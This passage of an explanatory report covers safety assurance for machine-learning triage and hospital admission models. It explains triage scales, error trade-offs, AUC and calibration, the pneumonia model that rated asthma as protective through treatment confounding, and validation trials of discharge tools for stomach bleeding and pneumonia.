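# Safety assurance of machine-learning triage and hospital admission decisions

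## How hospitals decide on admission and how a prediction model is judged

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This report covers statistical and machine-learning models that hospitals use in their emergency departments. From a patient's record and first measurements, such a model estimates how urgently the patient needs care, or how likely the patient is to need a hospital bed, need intensive care or die. Nurses and doctors make the same estimates without software, and they make many of them. Americans made about 155 million emergency visits in 2022, according to the *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, a yearly sample of hospital records from the CDC, the US public health agency.

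The two decisions that matter most are triage and disposition. Triage sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care, and a nurse usually does it within minutes. Disposition is the decision at the end of the visit about whether to admit, observe, transfer or discharge the patient. A doctor usually makes this decision, often hours after triage and with test results available.

### From the front door to a bed

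The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes a 57-year-old who has been coughing for several days and had a fever the night before. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is the five-level triage scale most used in the United States, and level 1 is the most urgent. To assign a level, the triage nurse works through four questions in a fixed order.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or a blood transfusion. If so, the patient is level 1. Otherwise, the patient is level 2 if the situation is high-risk, or if the patient is newly confused, lethargic, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many different kinds of resource the department will use before it can decide the patient's disposition. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more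 mean level 3. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Pills, splints and prescriptions don't count. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

The coughing patient doesn't need immediate life-saving treatment and could have pneumonia or a passing virus. Needing blood tests and an X-ray would put the patient at level 3. But the nurse then counts 26 breaths a minute and measures an oxygen saturation of 90%, which makes the patient level 2 under the handbook.

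Hospitals can use a prediction model as early as triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that suggests a triage level within seconds, based on the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. It estimates the probability of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, the model suggests level 1 or 2. It sorts the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse sees the suggestion with an explanation and may assign a different level.

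The level decides the patient's place in line. Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI sets no target time for seeing a doctor. In the CDC figures, the median wait to see a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant was 16 minutes. The mean was 38 minutes because at least 6% of patients waited two hours or more. Level 3 patients tend to have long waits, and ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, reports that 50 to 70% of all patients are assigned to that level.

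A doctor then takes a history, examines the patient and orders tests. About half of all visits last between two and six hours, and nearly one in five lasts longer. During those hours a model can forecast admission, so that staff can start looking for a bed before the doctor decides. It can also estimate the risk of death or intensive care, which may prompt staff to reassess a patient who seemed stable. Near the end of the visit, a model can advise discharge. This use has the least room for error, because hospital staff are no longer there to notice a mistake once the patient goes home.

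In 2013, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) described the doctor's choice as either keeping the patient in the hospital, to provide services or reduce risk, or sending the patient home because outpatient visits or other care would be safe. Under its regulation, the doctor's expectation should be based on the patient's history and other illnesses, the severity of the symptoms, the care the patient needs now, and the risk that something will go wrong. A risk model estimates this last factor numerically.

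A patient becomes an inpatient only when a doctor orders it and the hospital formally admits them. Until then, the patient is an outpatient, even after a night in a hospital bed, according to Medicare's *Inpatient or outpatient hospital status affects your costs*. Observation is outpatient care in which staff treat and monitor the patient while the doctor decides whether to admit them, typically within 24 to 48 hours.

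Whether a hospital stay is classed as inpatient or observation affects what Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, will pay for. CMS's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the "two-midnight rule" explains that Medicare generally pays for an inpatient stay when the doctor expects necessary hospital care to cross two midnights, and pays for shorter stays case by case. Days in observation do not count toward the three inpatient days a patient needs before Medicare will cover a skilled nursing facility. Two patients with the same illness, in identical beds, can therefore have different labels in a model's training data, which is one reason admission is a flawed target for prediction. Urgent patients are also not always admitted. The Emergency Nurses Association reminds nurses that a patient with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, is a level 1 who may well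 go home.

All these tools are clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. The usual safeguard is that a nurse or doctor reviews the output and may reject it before it affects care. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, weakens that safeguard.

### What the errors cost

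Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. They compared the triage level the nurse assigned with the care the patient went on to receive, and found that nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. This standard is strict because it assumes the nurse could have known on arrival what care the patient would need. Only about a third of the under-triage met the study's definition of meaningful. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients. The hospitals used version 4 of the index; version 5, from 2023, keeps the same basic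 algorithm but drops two questions from the high-risk step.

Under-triage can delay treatment. A second study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), followed 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered blood-pressure drugs after 118 minutes for the under-triaged, compared with 85 minutes for the correctly triaged. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, doctors ordered a beta-blocker after 48 minutes instead of 31, and the under-triaged spent about an hour longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. Patients with the most urgent type of heart attack had no meaningful delay. Nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram, so these patients had the key test within five minutes whatever their triage level.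 The study timed orders but did not measure deaths or disability, and the 2.4-minute delay in ordering brain scans may have made no difference to patients. Still, the heart attack results suggest that a simple protocol can protect patients from the effects of a triage error, with or without a model.

Excess caution also harms patients, though those harmed are harder to identify. A patient who stays unnecessarily risks a hospital infection, gets a bill, and occupies a bed that the next patient could use. Patients then back up in the emergency department. Sax and colleagues cite research in which prolonged waits there are associated with higher mortality and more readmissions. They also warn that efforts to reduce one kind of triage error may increase the other.

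### A worked example

Suppose a department handles 10,000 visits and 200 of the patients will need critical care. A model predicts each patient's risk on arrival, and staff receive a warning about each patient whose risk is above a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of the 200 whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of the other 9,800 whom it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 83%, the model finds 166 patients and misses 34. With a specificity of 76%, it wrongly flags 24% of the 9,800, which makes 2,352 false alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases:

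PPV = 166 / (166 + 2,352) ≈ 7%

A nurse who acts on every warning will respond to about 14 false alarms for each patient who needs critical care. True cases are so rare that a moderate error rate among 9,800 people produces far more warnings than a good detection rate among 200. If 1,000 of the 10,000 needed critical care, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 28%. Rarity can also make a poor model look accurate, since software that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of these patients.

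The same measures apply to triage by nurses, whose performance is the kind of baseline a model has to beat. Sax and colleagues counted patients as flagged if they were given an ESI level of 1 or 2, and as true cases if they received a major intervention such as mechanical ventilation or certain critical drugs. Sensitivity was 65.9% and specificity was 83.4%, so nurses missed about a third of the true cases and flagged about one in six of the other patients.

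Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows show invented but plausible results for the same model at a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 92% | 120 | 80 | 784 | 13% |
| Middle | 83% | 76% | 166 | 34 | 2,352 | 7% |
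| Low | 95% | 50% | 190 | 10 | 4,900 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 46 more patients but adds 1,568 false alarms, or 34 for each extra patient found. Lowering it again finds another 24 patients, at about 106 false alarms each. The best row therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The high threshold does the least harm if missing a patient is as bad as 20 false alarms, the middle one if it is as bad as 50, and the low one if it is as bad as 150. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, staff should get a warning whenever the risk exceeds 1/(1 + R), which is about 2% when R is 50. R can't be found in any data set, so somebody at the hospital has to choose it. A hospital that accepts the vendor's default threshold also accepts the value of R it implies, without discussing it.

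Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 200 × 9,800, or 1.96 million, such pairs of patients, and the three rows of the table imply an AUC of roughly 0.86. Real models score about as well. In a systematic review, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of critical illness or deterioration in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. For models that predict admission or disposition, AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.93.

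Those numbers are respectable, but all three rows of the table have the same AUC, even though a nurse's working day would be very different under each. Ashour and El-Banna note that a high AUC does not establish that a model is better at the thresholds clinicians would use, or that patients do better. They also projected that AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That projection depends on assumed thresholds and an assumed rate of illness, and no hospital has observed these results.

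AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 50 of every 500 patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome. If a fault halved all of that model's predictions, the ranking of patients would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But a doctor who sends home everyone below 5% would now send home people whose real risk is almost 10%. Poor calibration may therefore be more dangerous than poor ranking for advice to discharge, because the decision depends on the predicted risk itself. The review found that studies often report calibration inadequately.

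### What safety assurance has to show

Anyone vouching for one of these models has to show four things. First, the model has to predict the right thing. Hospital records can be misleading here, because admission partly reflects payment rules and because past treatment may have lowered the death rate of patients who are in fact in danger (treatment confounding). Second, the model has to work on the hospital's own patients. This requires external validation, meaning tests on patients from a place or period that the developers did not use, and tests at the hospital itself, broken down by the groups that triage already serves badly. Third, decisions have to improve when nurses and doctors use the model. Old records can't show this, because it depends on which warnings people act on. Fourth, the benefit has to last while patients, treatments and habits change, so someone has to keep measuring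 it after the launch. A safety case is a document that sets out this argument and its evidence. It covers one stated use, because the same model, with the same AUC, might be safe enough for finding beds early but far from safe enough for sending people home.

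## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of the hospital. About one in nine of the inpatients they studied died, but many of the others might have recovered at home on antibiotic pills. They planned to estimate, when each patient arrived, the probability that the patient would die, then admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The project's most accurate models were never used in patient care, because a simpler model trained on the same kind of data contained a rule that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly.

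### Learning from patients who were all in the hospital

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Clinical experts picked 46 features to describe each patient, including age, other illnesses such as asthma and cancer, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings. The team trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

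One of the eight was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One program searched the records for if-then rules, such as one that predicts high risk when systolic blood pressure is below 60. A second program chose a subset of these rules according to the cost of each kind of error. R, from the previous section, is the relative cost of a miss, here a patient rated low risk who then dies. With R set to 1, the chosen rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but they did so by rating nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. With R set to 30, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the model was far more useful because only 15 of the 1,521 patients it rated as low risk died. This met the project doctors' target of a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk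 group.

The researchers knew it was a problem that all these patients had been in the hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model built on such data predicts death among inpatients. Using it to send people home assumes that low-risk inpatients would have done no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997. They added that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home.

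### Why asthma looked protective

Neither paper includes a rule about asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), written some twenty years later, describes one. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project's neural networks. According to the 2015 paper, the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious complication of pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd, but it described the records correctly. Asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

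Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 asthma patients arrive with pneumonia. All of them receive intensive care, and 50 die. If they had been sent home, 200 would have died. The records contain only the 50 deaths, so a model trained on those records estimates a risk of 5%, less than half the 11% for pneumonia patients in general. That estimate is correct for patients who will receive intensive care. But a hospital that sent home everyone with an estimated risk below 6% would send home all 1,000, and 150 more people would die. The project's doctors had a limit of about 1% in mind, so no one would have been sent home because of asthma alone. The danger was to asthma patients whose other results looked good, because the asthma rule could lower their estimated risk below the limit.

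This is treatment confounding. The records show one probability, and the decision to discharge depends on another:

P(death | patient's features, usual care)

P(death | patient's features, care at home)

For a patient with a mild infection who would have recovered anywhere, the risk of death with hospital care is nearly the same as the risk without it. Asthma patients had a low risk with the care they received because doctors believed their risk would be high without it and treated them accordingly.

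The usual model tests don't detect this problem. The 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients received the same intensive care, so a model with the asthma rule would have scored better than one without it. External validation would probably have missed the problem too, since doctors elsewhere also treat asthma patients with extra caution. More records of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of asthma patients' risk with that care, when the admission decision depends on their risk without it.

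However, intensive care may not explain the whole pattern. Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients received it, and later studies point to other causes. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) reports on about 227,000 American inpatients with pneumonia or one of two other kinds of infection, excluding anyone who had ever smoked. After statistical adjustment, those with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in the hospital. One of the researchers suggests in Cleveland Clinic's *asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* that the inflammation in asthma may strengthen the body's defenses. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers only patients already in intensive care with severe sepsis. Of the 125 with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without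 asthma. Admission to intensive care can't account for that difference, because all the patients had been admitted.

Asthma patients also differ from other pneumonia patients in age and smoking. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues studied 4,079 pneumonia patients and found that those with asthma were on average 57 years old, against 66 for the rest, and that fewer of them smoked. The pneumonia models could allow for age, but smoking was not among their 46 features. These studies put in doubt how large a correction the model needed. It would still be reckless to send asthma patients home because of them, since the two that compare death rates also included only hospitalized patients.

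### The flaws nobody had found

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that on one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures for a different group of 2,287 patients from five institutions in the United States and Canada, some of whom had been treated at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The best model averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. During training, the networks also learned to predict related facts such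 as the length and cost of the hospital stay, which helped them distinguish moderate-risk patients from low-risk ones.

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 makes the networks' advantage over logistic regression look larger than it was. Logistic regression scored 0.83 when the researchers trained it on 800 or 1,200 patients, and dropped to 0.77 only with the full 1,601. They suspected that how they selected variables caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851 on the same test, close enough to the best network's 0.863 that the difference could be chance. On the older set of 14,199 patients, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to show a real difference between logistic regression and any of the other models.

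The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have done so too. They knew they could retrain the networks without asthma patients, remove asthma from the list of features, or alter the data so that asthma patients counted as deaths. None of these fixes is perfect. For example, a network without the asthma feature might have learned part of the same pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 features. But Caruana and colleagues are clear that the researchers ruled the networks out because they worried about similar patterns they had not found, not because of the asthma problem. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might rate pregnancy as protective and advise against admission, and nobody would know until women came to harm.

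A doctor can read each rule in a list and delete the dangerous ones. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that a trained neural network is hard to inspect and hard to add medical knowledge to. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could correct that by changing a single weight.

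Doctors on the project also used the 14,199 records to build a simpler tool. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) describes this tool, a rule that sorts patients into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days. The rule was also built from inpatient records only, but it later predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the second dataset, which included people treated at home.

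### A model that doctors can read and edit

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer method that was meant to be both accurate and readable. In logistic regression, a feature such as age usually has one weight, so each extra year changes the score by the same amount. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a curve, which can stay flat until 50 and climb steeply after 66. The 2015 version also includes some pairs of features, and its formula is:

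log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature and gives the points that a patient's value adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The software fits the single curves first and then searches for pairs that reduce the error that remains. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The prediction depends only on the baseline and these terms, and a doctor can look at a graph of each term.

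To calculate the probability of death, the model adds the patient's points to a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other terms sum to zero, the score is at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the probability of death is at least 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858 with pairs and 0.854 without them. Boosted trees scored 0.849 and random forests 0.846, though both combine many decision trees and are much harder to read. Logistic regression scored 0.843. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to an American scientific society, reports that the new model performed as well as the best neural networks of the 1990s on the same data.

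The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can remove the term by setting its graph to zero, or redraw the graph so that asthma adds to the risk score. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the predictions for everyone else.

Choosing the size of the edit is harder. In the invented example, the model's 5% corresponds to a score of −2.94 and the true risk at home, 20%, to −1.39, so an expert would have to add about 1.55 points. Deleting the asthma term would raise otherwise average asthma patients only to about 11%, roughly half their true risk at home. The expert would have to estimate the rest from medical judgment or another study, because nobody in these records was treated at home.

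The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, receive earlier and more aggressive care. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, and the model rated zero as low risk. A true value is never zero, but the database used zero for both normal and missing results, and doctors often skip the test when a patient looks well. Heart rate was also zero for 91% of patients, and no values between 40 and 120 were recorded.

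A hospital could easily make this quirk dangerous. Blood results are not yet available at triage. If the software recorded the missing results as zeros, it would lower the predicted risk of every patient, including the sickest, as though a doctor had judged them well enough to skip the test.

### What a reader of the model can get wrong

In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that had been trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. The pneumonia case is good evidence that reading a model can expose flaws that accuracy tests miss, but weaker evidence that experts will then make the right changes.

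The 1997 paper lists the chest pain feature as pleuritic chest pain, the sharp kind that comes with breathing. By 2015 the label had become "history of chest pain", which could lead a doctor to think of heart disease. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Clinical Evidence Handbook* cites a review of 33,148 people with pneumonia in which pleuritic pain was associated with half the odds of death, so the link between chest pain and lower risk is not peculiar to one database. The link may still result from earlier treatment, since pain sends people to the doctor sooner. But pleuritic pain may also mark a less deadly form of the illness, in which case an expert who deleted the term would be discarding true information. The expert cannot tell which explanation is right from the graph, which looks the same in both cases.

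Harmful patterns can also look sensible. The model's predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the jump might be a statistical artifact, or might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently and more of them die as a result. Most doctors would not question the jump because they expect risk to rise with age. The asthma rule stood out only because it contradicted what doctors already knew.

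Caruana and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the model "is not causal" and leave it to human experts to work out why a feature is associated with higher or lower risk.

Larger models are also harder to read. The same paper describes a second additive model, with 3,956 features, that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.78. It had far too many terms to go through, so the paper shows only the six that mattered most for each of three patients. This is useful for checking a single prediction, but it could easily miss a dangerous term that affects one patient in five hundred.

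This history also offers a case for opaque models. The researchers found the asthma pattern in a readable model and concluded that the networks shared it. A hospital could deliberately do the same, using a readable model to find faults in its data and a more accurate opaque one for patients. This check would still miss any pattern that only the opaque model had learned, which was the researchers' original worry. For pneumonia, the gain in accuracy was so small that the risk was hardly worth taking. Where an opaque model is much better, the choice is harder because refusing it also leads to deaths. Other researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong recommendation at the bedside.

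### Naming the treatment in the prediction

Changing what the model predicts would address the asthma problem more directly. "Risk of death within 30 days" doesn't specify what care the patient receives during those days. A decision about discharge needs the risk of death within 30 days if the patient goes home with antibiotics. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends models of this kind and calls the approach "prediction under intervention". Such models ideally learn from randomized trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to adjust for whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and they can't be sure they have measured all of it.

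If a hospital has never sent an asthma patient with pneumonia home, no statistical adjustment to its data can show how such patients would do at home. It is safer to exclude them from the model's stated use and let doctors decide.

In the 2005 study, the best network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients at the threshold the researchers examined, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280 patients, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network therefore seems to match the doctors' safety record while avoiding many admissions, and the researchers estimated that this would save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in the hospital, and Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that they would have done equally well at home. If sending them home had led to just five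 more dire outcomes, the network's rate would have been 2.5%, worse than the doctors'.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that monitoring a model's accuracy after deployment can fail to reveal that it harms patients. In their hypothetical example, a center wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy in end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumor growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumors, who live longest. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

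Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors, and all of them used to receive radiotherapy. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived for six months, which gives the model an AUC of 0.60. After the change, 60 of the slow group still survive for six months, but only 20 of the fast group do. The AUC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die, because the model's prediction of poorer survival in the fast group has become more accurate.

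Retraining can make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. Doctors stop offering ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without the machine these patients die, and the next version of the model, trained on those deaths, predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival.

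In the pneumonia case, by contrast, the AUC would have fallen, because asthma patients sent home would have died despite a low predicted risk. A hospital monitoring the AUC would have had a warning, but only after the deaths. The AUC can also fall because a model helps patients. If staff give extra treatment to the patients a model flags, and the treatment works, fewer of them die and the model's predictions look wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to tell harm from benefit in a simple setting, where a model splits patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. When the hospital starts treating only the high-risk group, a falling AUC means harm if it used to treat everyone, and benefit if it used to treat no one.

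They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference to the outcome. A useful model changes the outcomes it predicts, so its old predictions should stop matching them. Hospitals that monitor a model therefore need to track patients' outcomes and changes in their treatment, as well as the model's accuracy.

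According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best test is to give the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers who don't have it. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar test for pneumonia in 1997. They said their decision aid would be worth using if doctors who had it sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well. Such trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date, and most models are never tested this way. A decision tool for pneumonia was eventually tested in a trial in everyday use at hospitals in Utah.

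## Three risk models tested for deciding who can go home

Some patients with pneumonia, stomach bleeding or heart failure need a hospital bed, and others would do as well at home. Researchers have built models for this choice in all three illnesses, but the evidence for them differs greatly. It is weakest for the most complex, a machine-learning model for bleeding that did better than older scores on the records of past patients. The other two models are simple, and hospitals have tried them on current patients. Sixteen community hospitals in Utah put the pneumonia tool into daily use and compared deaths before and after. Ten hospitals in Ontario adopted the heart-failure score in random order, which gives the strongest evidence of the three.

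### A discharge threshold for stomach bleeding

Some patients who arrive with bleeding from the stomach or nearby need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding. Others can go home and come back for an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach with a camera on a tube. Doctors usually tell them apart with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, pulse, blood tests, and signs or conditions such as fainting or liver disease. Most guidelines recommend using a score of 0 or 1 to identify patients who can safely go home, according to *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Orpen-Palmer and Stanley, 2023).

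But few patients score so low. Shung, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Machine Learning Model That Outperforms Clinical Risk Scoring Systems*, tried to identify more patients who could go home. They trained a gradient-boosting model on data from 1,958 patients in the United States, Scotland, England and Denmark. This type of model builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They tested it on 399 patients from Singapore and New Zealand, where it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score and less than 0.70 for two other scores.

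The model by Shung and colleagues predicts whether a patient will receive a transfusion, have a procedure to stop the bleeding, or die within 30 days. This choice of outcome avoids much of the treatment confounding that affected the 1990s pneumonia project. A patient saved by a transfusion counts as high risk, whereas a model that predicted only deaths would count the same patient as low risk. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a newer model that predicts only deaths, with an AUC of 0.882 on 7,166 patients from another hospital system. That model may be useful for spotting patients in danger, but it would be a poor guide to who can go home. Some treatment confounding remains even in the Shung model, because a patient who stopped bleeding thanks to drugs given in the hospital still counts as low risk.

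One can set a discharge threshold by ranking patients by predicted risk and drawing the line just below the lowest-risk patient who had the outcome. Sensitivity is then 100%, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who could have gone home. At that sensitivity, specificity was 26% for the model and 12% for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. If 1,000 patients arrived and 400 needed treatment, 156 of the other 600 could go home using the model, compared with 72 using the score.

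In the Consultant360 podcast *Dennis Shung, MD, on Machine-Learning Risk Score for Upper GI Bleeding*, Shung says the machine-learning score finds two and a half times as many low-risk patients as a Glasgow-Blatchford score of zero would, but the published specificities imply slightly more than twice as many. The gain would be smaller at a hospital that already sends home patients who score 1 on Glasgow-Blatchford.

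A model with 100% sensitivity in one group of patients may still miss someone in the next group who ranks lower and needs a transfusion. With a specificity of 26%, no more than about 100 of the 399 patients in Singapore and New Zealand could have gone home. If none of 100 patients sent home comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3% (by a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of patients). Showing that the rate is below 1%, the limit that the doctors on the pneumonia project had in mind, would take about 300 discharges without a bad outcome.

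A hospital also cannot realistically aim for zero misses. If R is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, that aim would require an infinite R and a threshold of zero, and nobody would go home. It is more honest for the hospital to state the rate of harm it will accept and check whether the model stays below it.

No doctor saw the model's output in this study, so the study can't show how many more patients doctors would discharge. Doctors may not use a score at all. Shung mentions a survey from around 2014 in which only 30% of clinicians had ever used one for bleeding. The comparison also can't show how the extra patients would do at home, since many of them stayed in the hospital. Nurses, students and doctors had extracted the data from the records by hand, with more care than a busy emergency department can take. Shung called the tool experimental and said nobody had validated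 it in a prospective trial.

A later paper by Shung, Chan and colleagues, *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, compares clinical scores with a model that takes its data directly from the hospital's electronic record. This removes the need to enter numbers by hand, which Shung thinks is one reason doctors avoid the existing scores. But the paper again compares only predictions. A trial would be needed to show whether doctors who have such a model send more people home, and whether those people are safe there.

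### The Utah pneumonia tool

Intermountain Healthcare, a nonprofit hospital group, ran a trial of that sort for pneumonia. *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called ePNa that collects data on current and earlier visits from the patient's electronic record. It helps the doctor decide whether the patient has pneumonia, which tests to order, which antibiotic to give, and whether to treat the patient at home, on a ward or in intensive care.

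ePNa bases its advice on where to treat a patient partly on a score called eCURB, which uses confusion, blood urea nitrogen, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and age to estimate the probability of death within 30 days. A probability of 5% or more is a reason to admit, and so is low blood oxygen, whatever the score. A separate score estimates the risk of drug-resistant bacteria and guides the choice of antibiotic. The rest of the logic comes from national pneumonia guidelines, which also list nine lesser signs of severe illness. The review *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* classifies ePNa as an AI-based system, although a doctor could work through most of its reasoning by hand.

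In 2009 and 2010, long before ePNa, doctors in seven Intermountain emergency departments had a paper guideline with a similar score but rarely used it, according to *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*. ePNa mostly added convenience, because it fills in the numbers itself.

The hospitals switched to the tool in six groups, at two-month intervals, between December 2017 and November 2018. In this stepped-wedge design, every site starts with usual care and the sites adopt the new method in turn until all of them have it. On any given date during the rollout, some hospitals have the tool and others don't, so researchers can compare hospitals in the same month as well as each hospital with its own past. A before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a mild flu season. Each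 hospital switches as a whole because a doctor who has used the tool for one patient will probably treat the next one differently too. The protocol of the *PLUS-IS-LESS project*, a Swiss trial on chest infections, gives this reason for the same design.

Unlike most such trials, Intermountain's did not choose at random which sites went first. An earlier study had found fewer deaths at four hospitals with ePNa than at three without it, and the company had promised those three that they would be next. This order was fair to the hospitals, but because it was not random, other differences between early and late sites could more easily distort the result.

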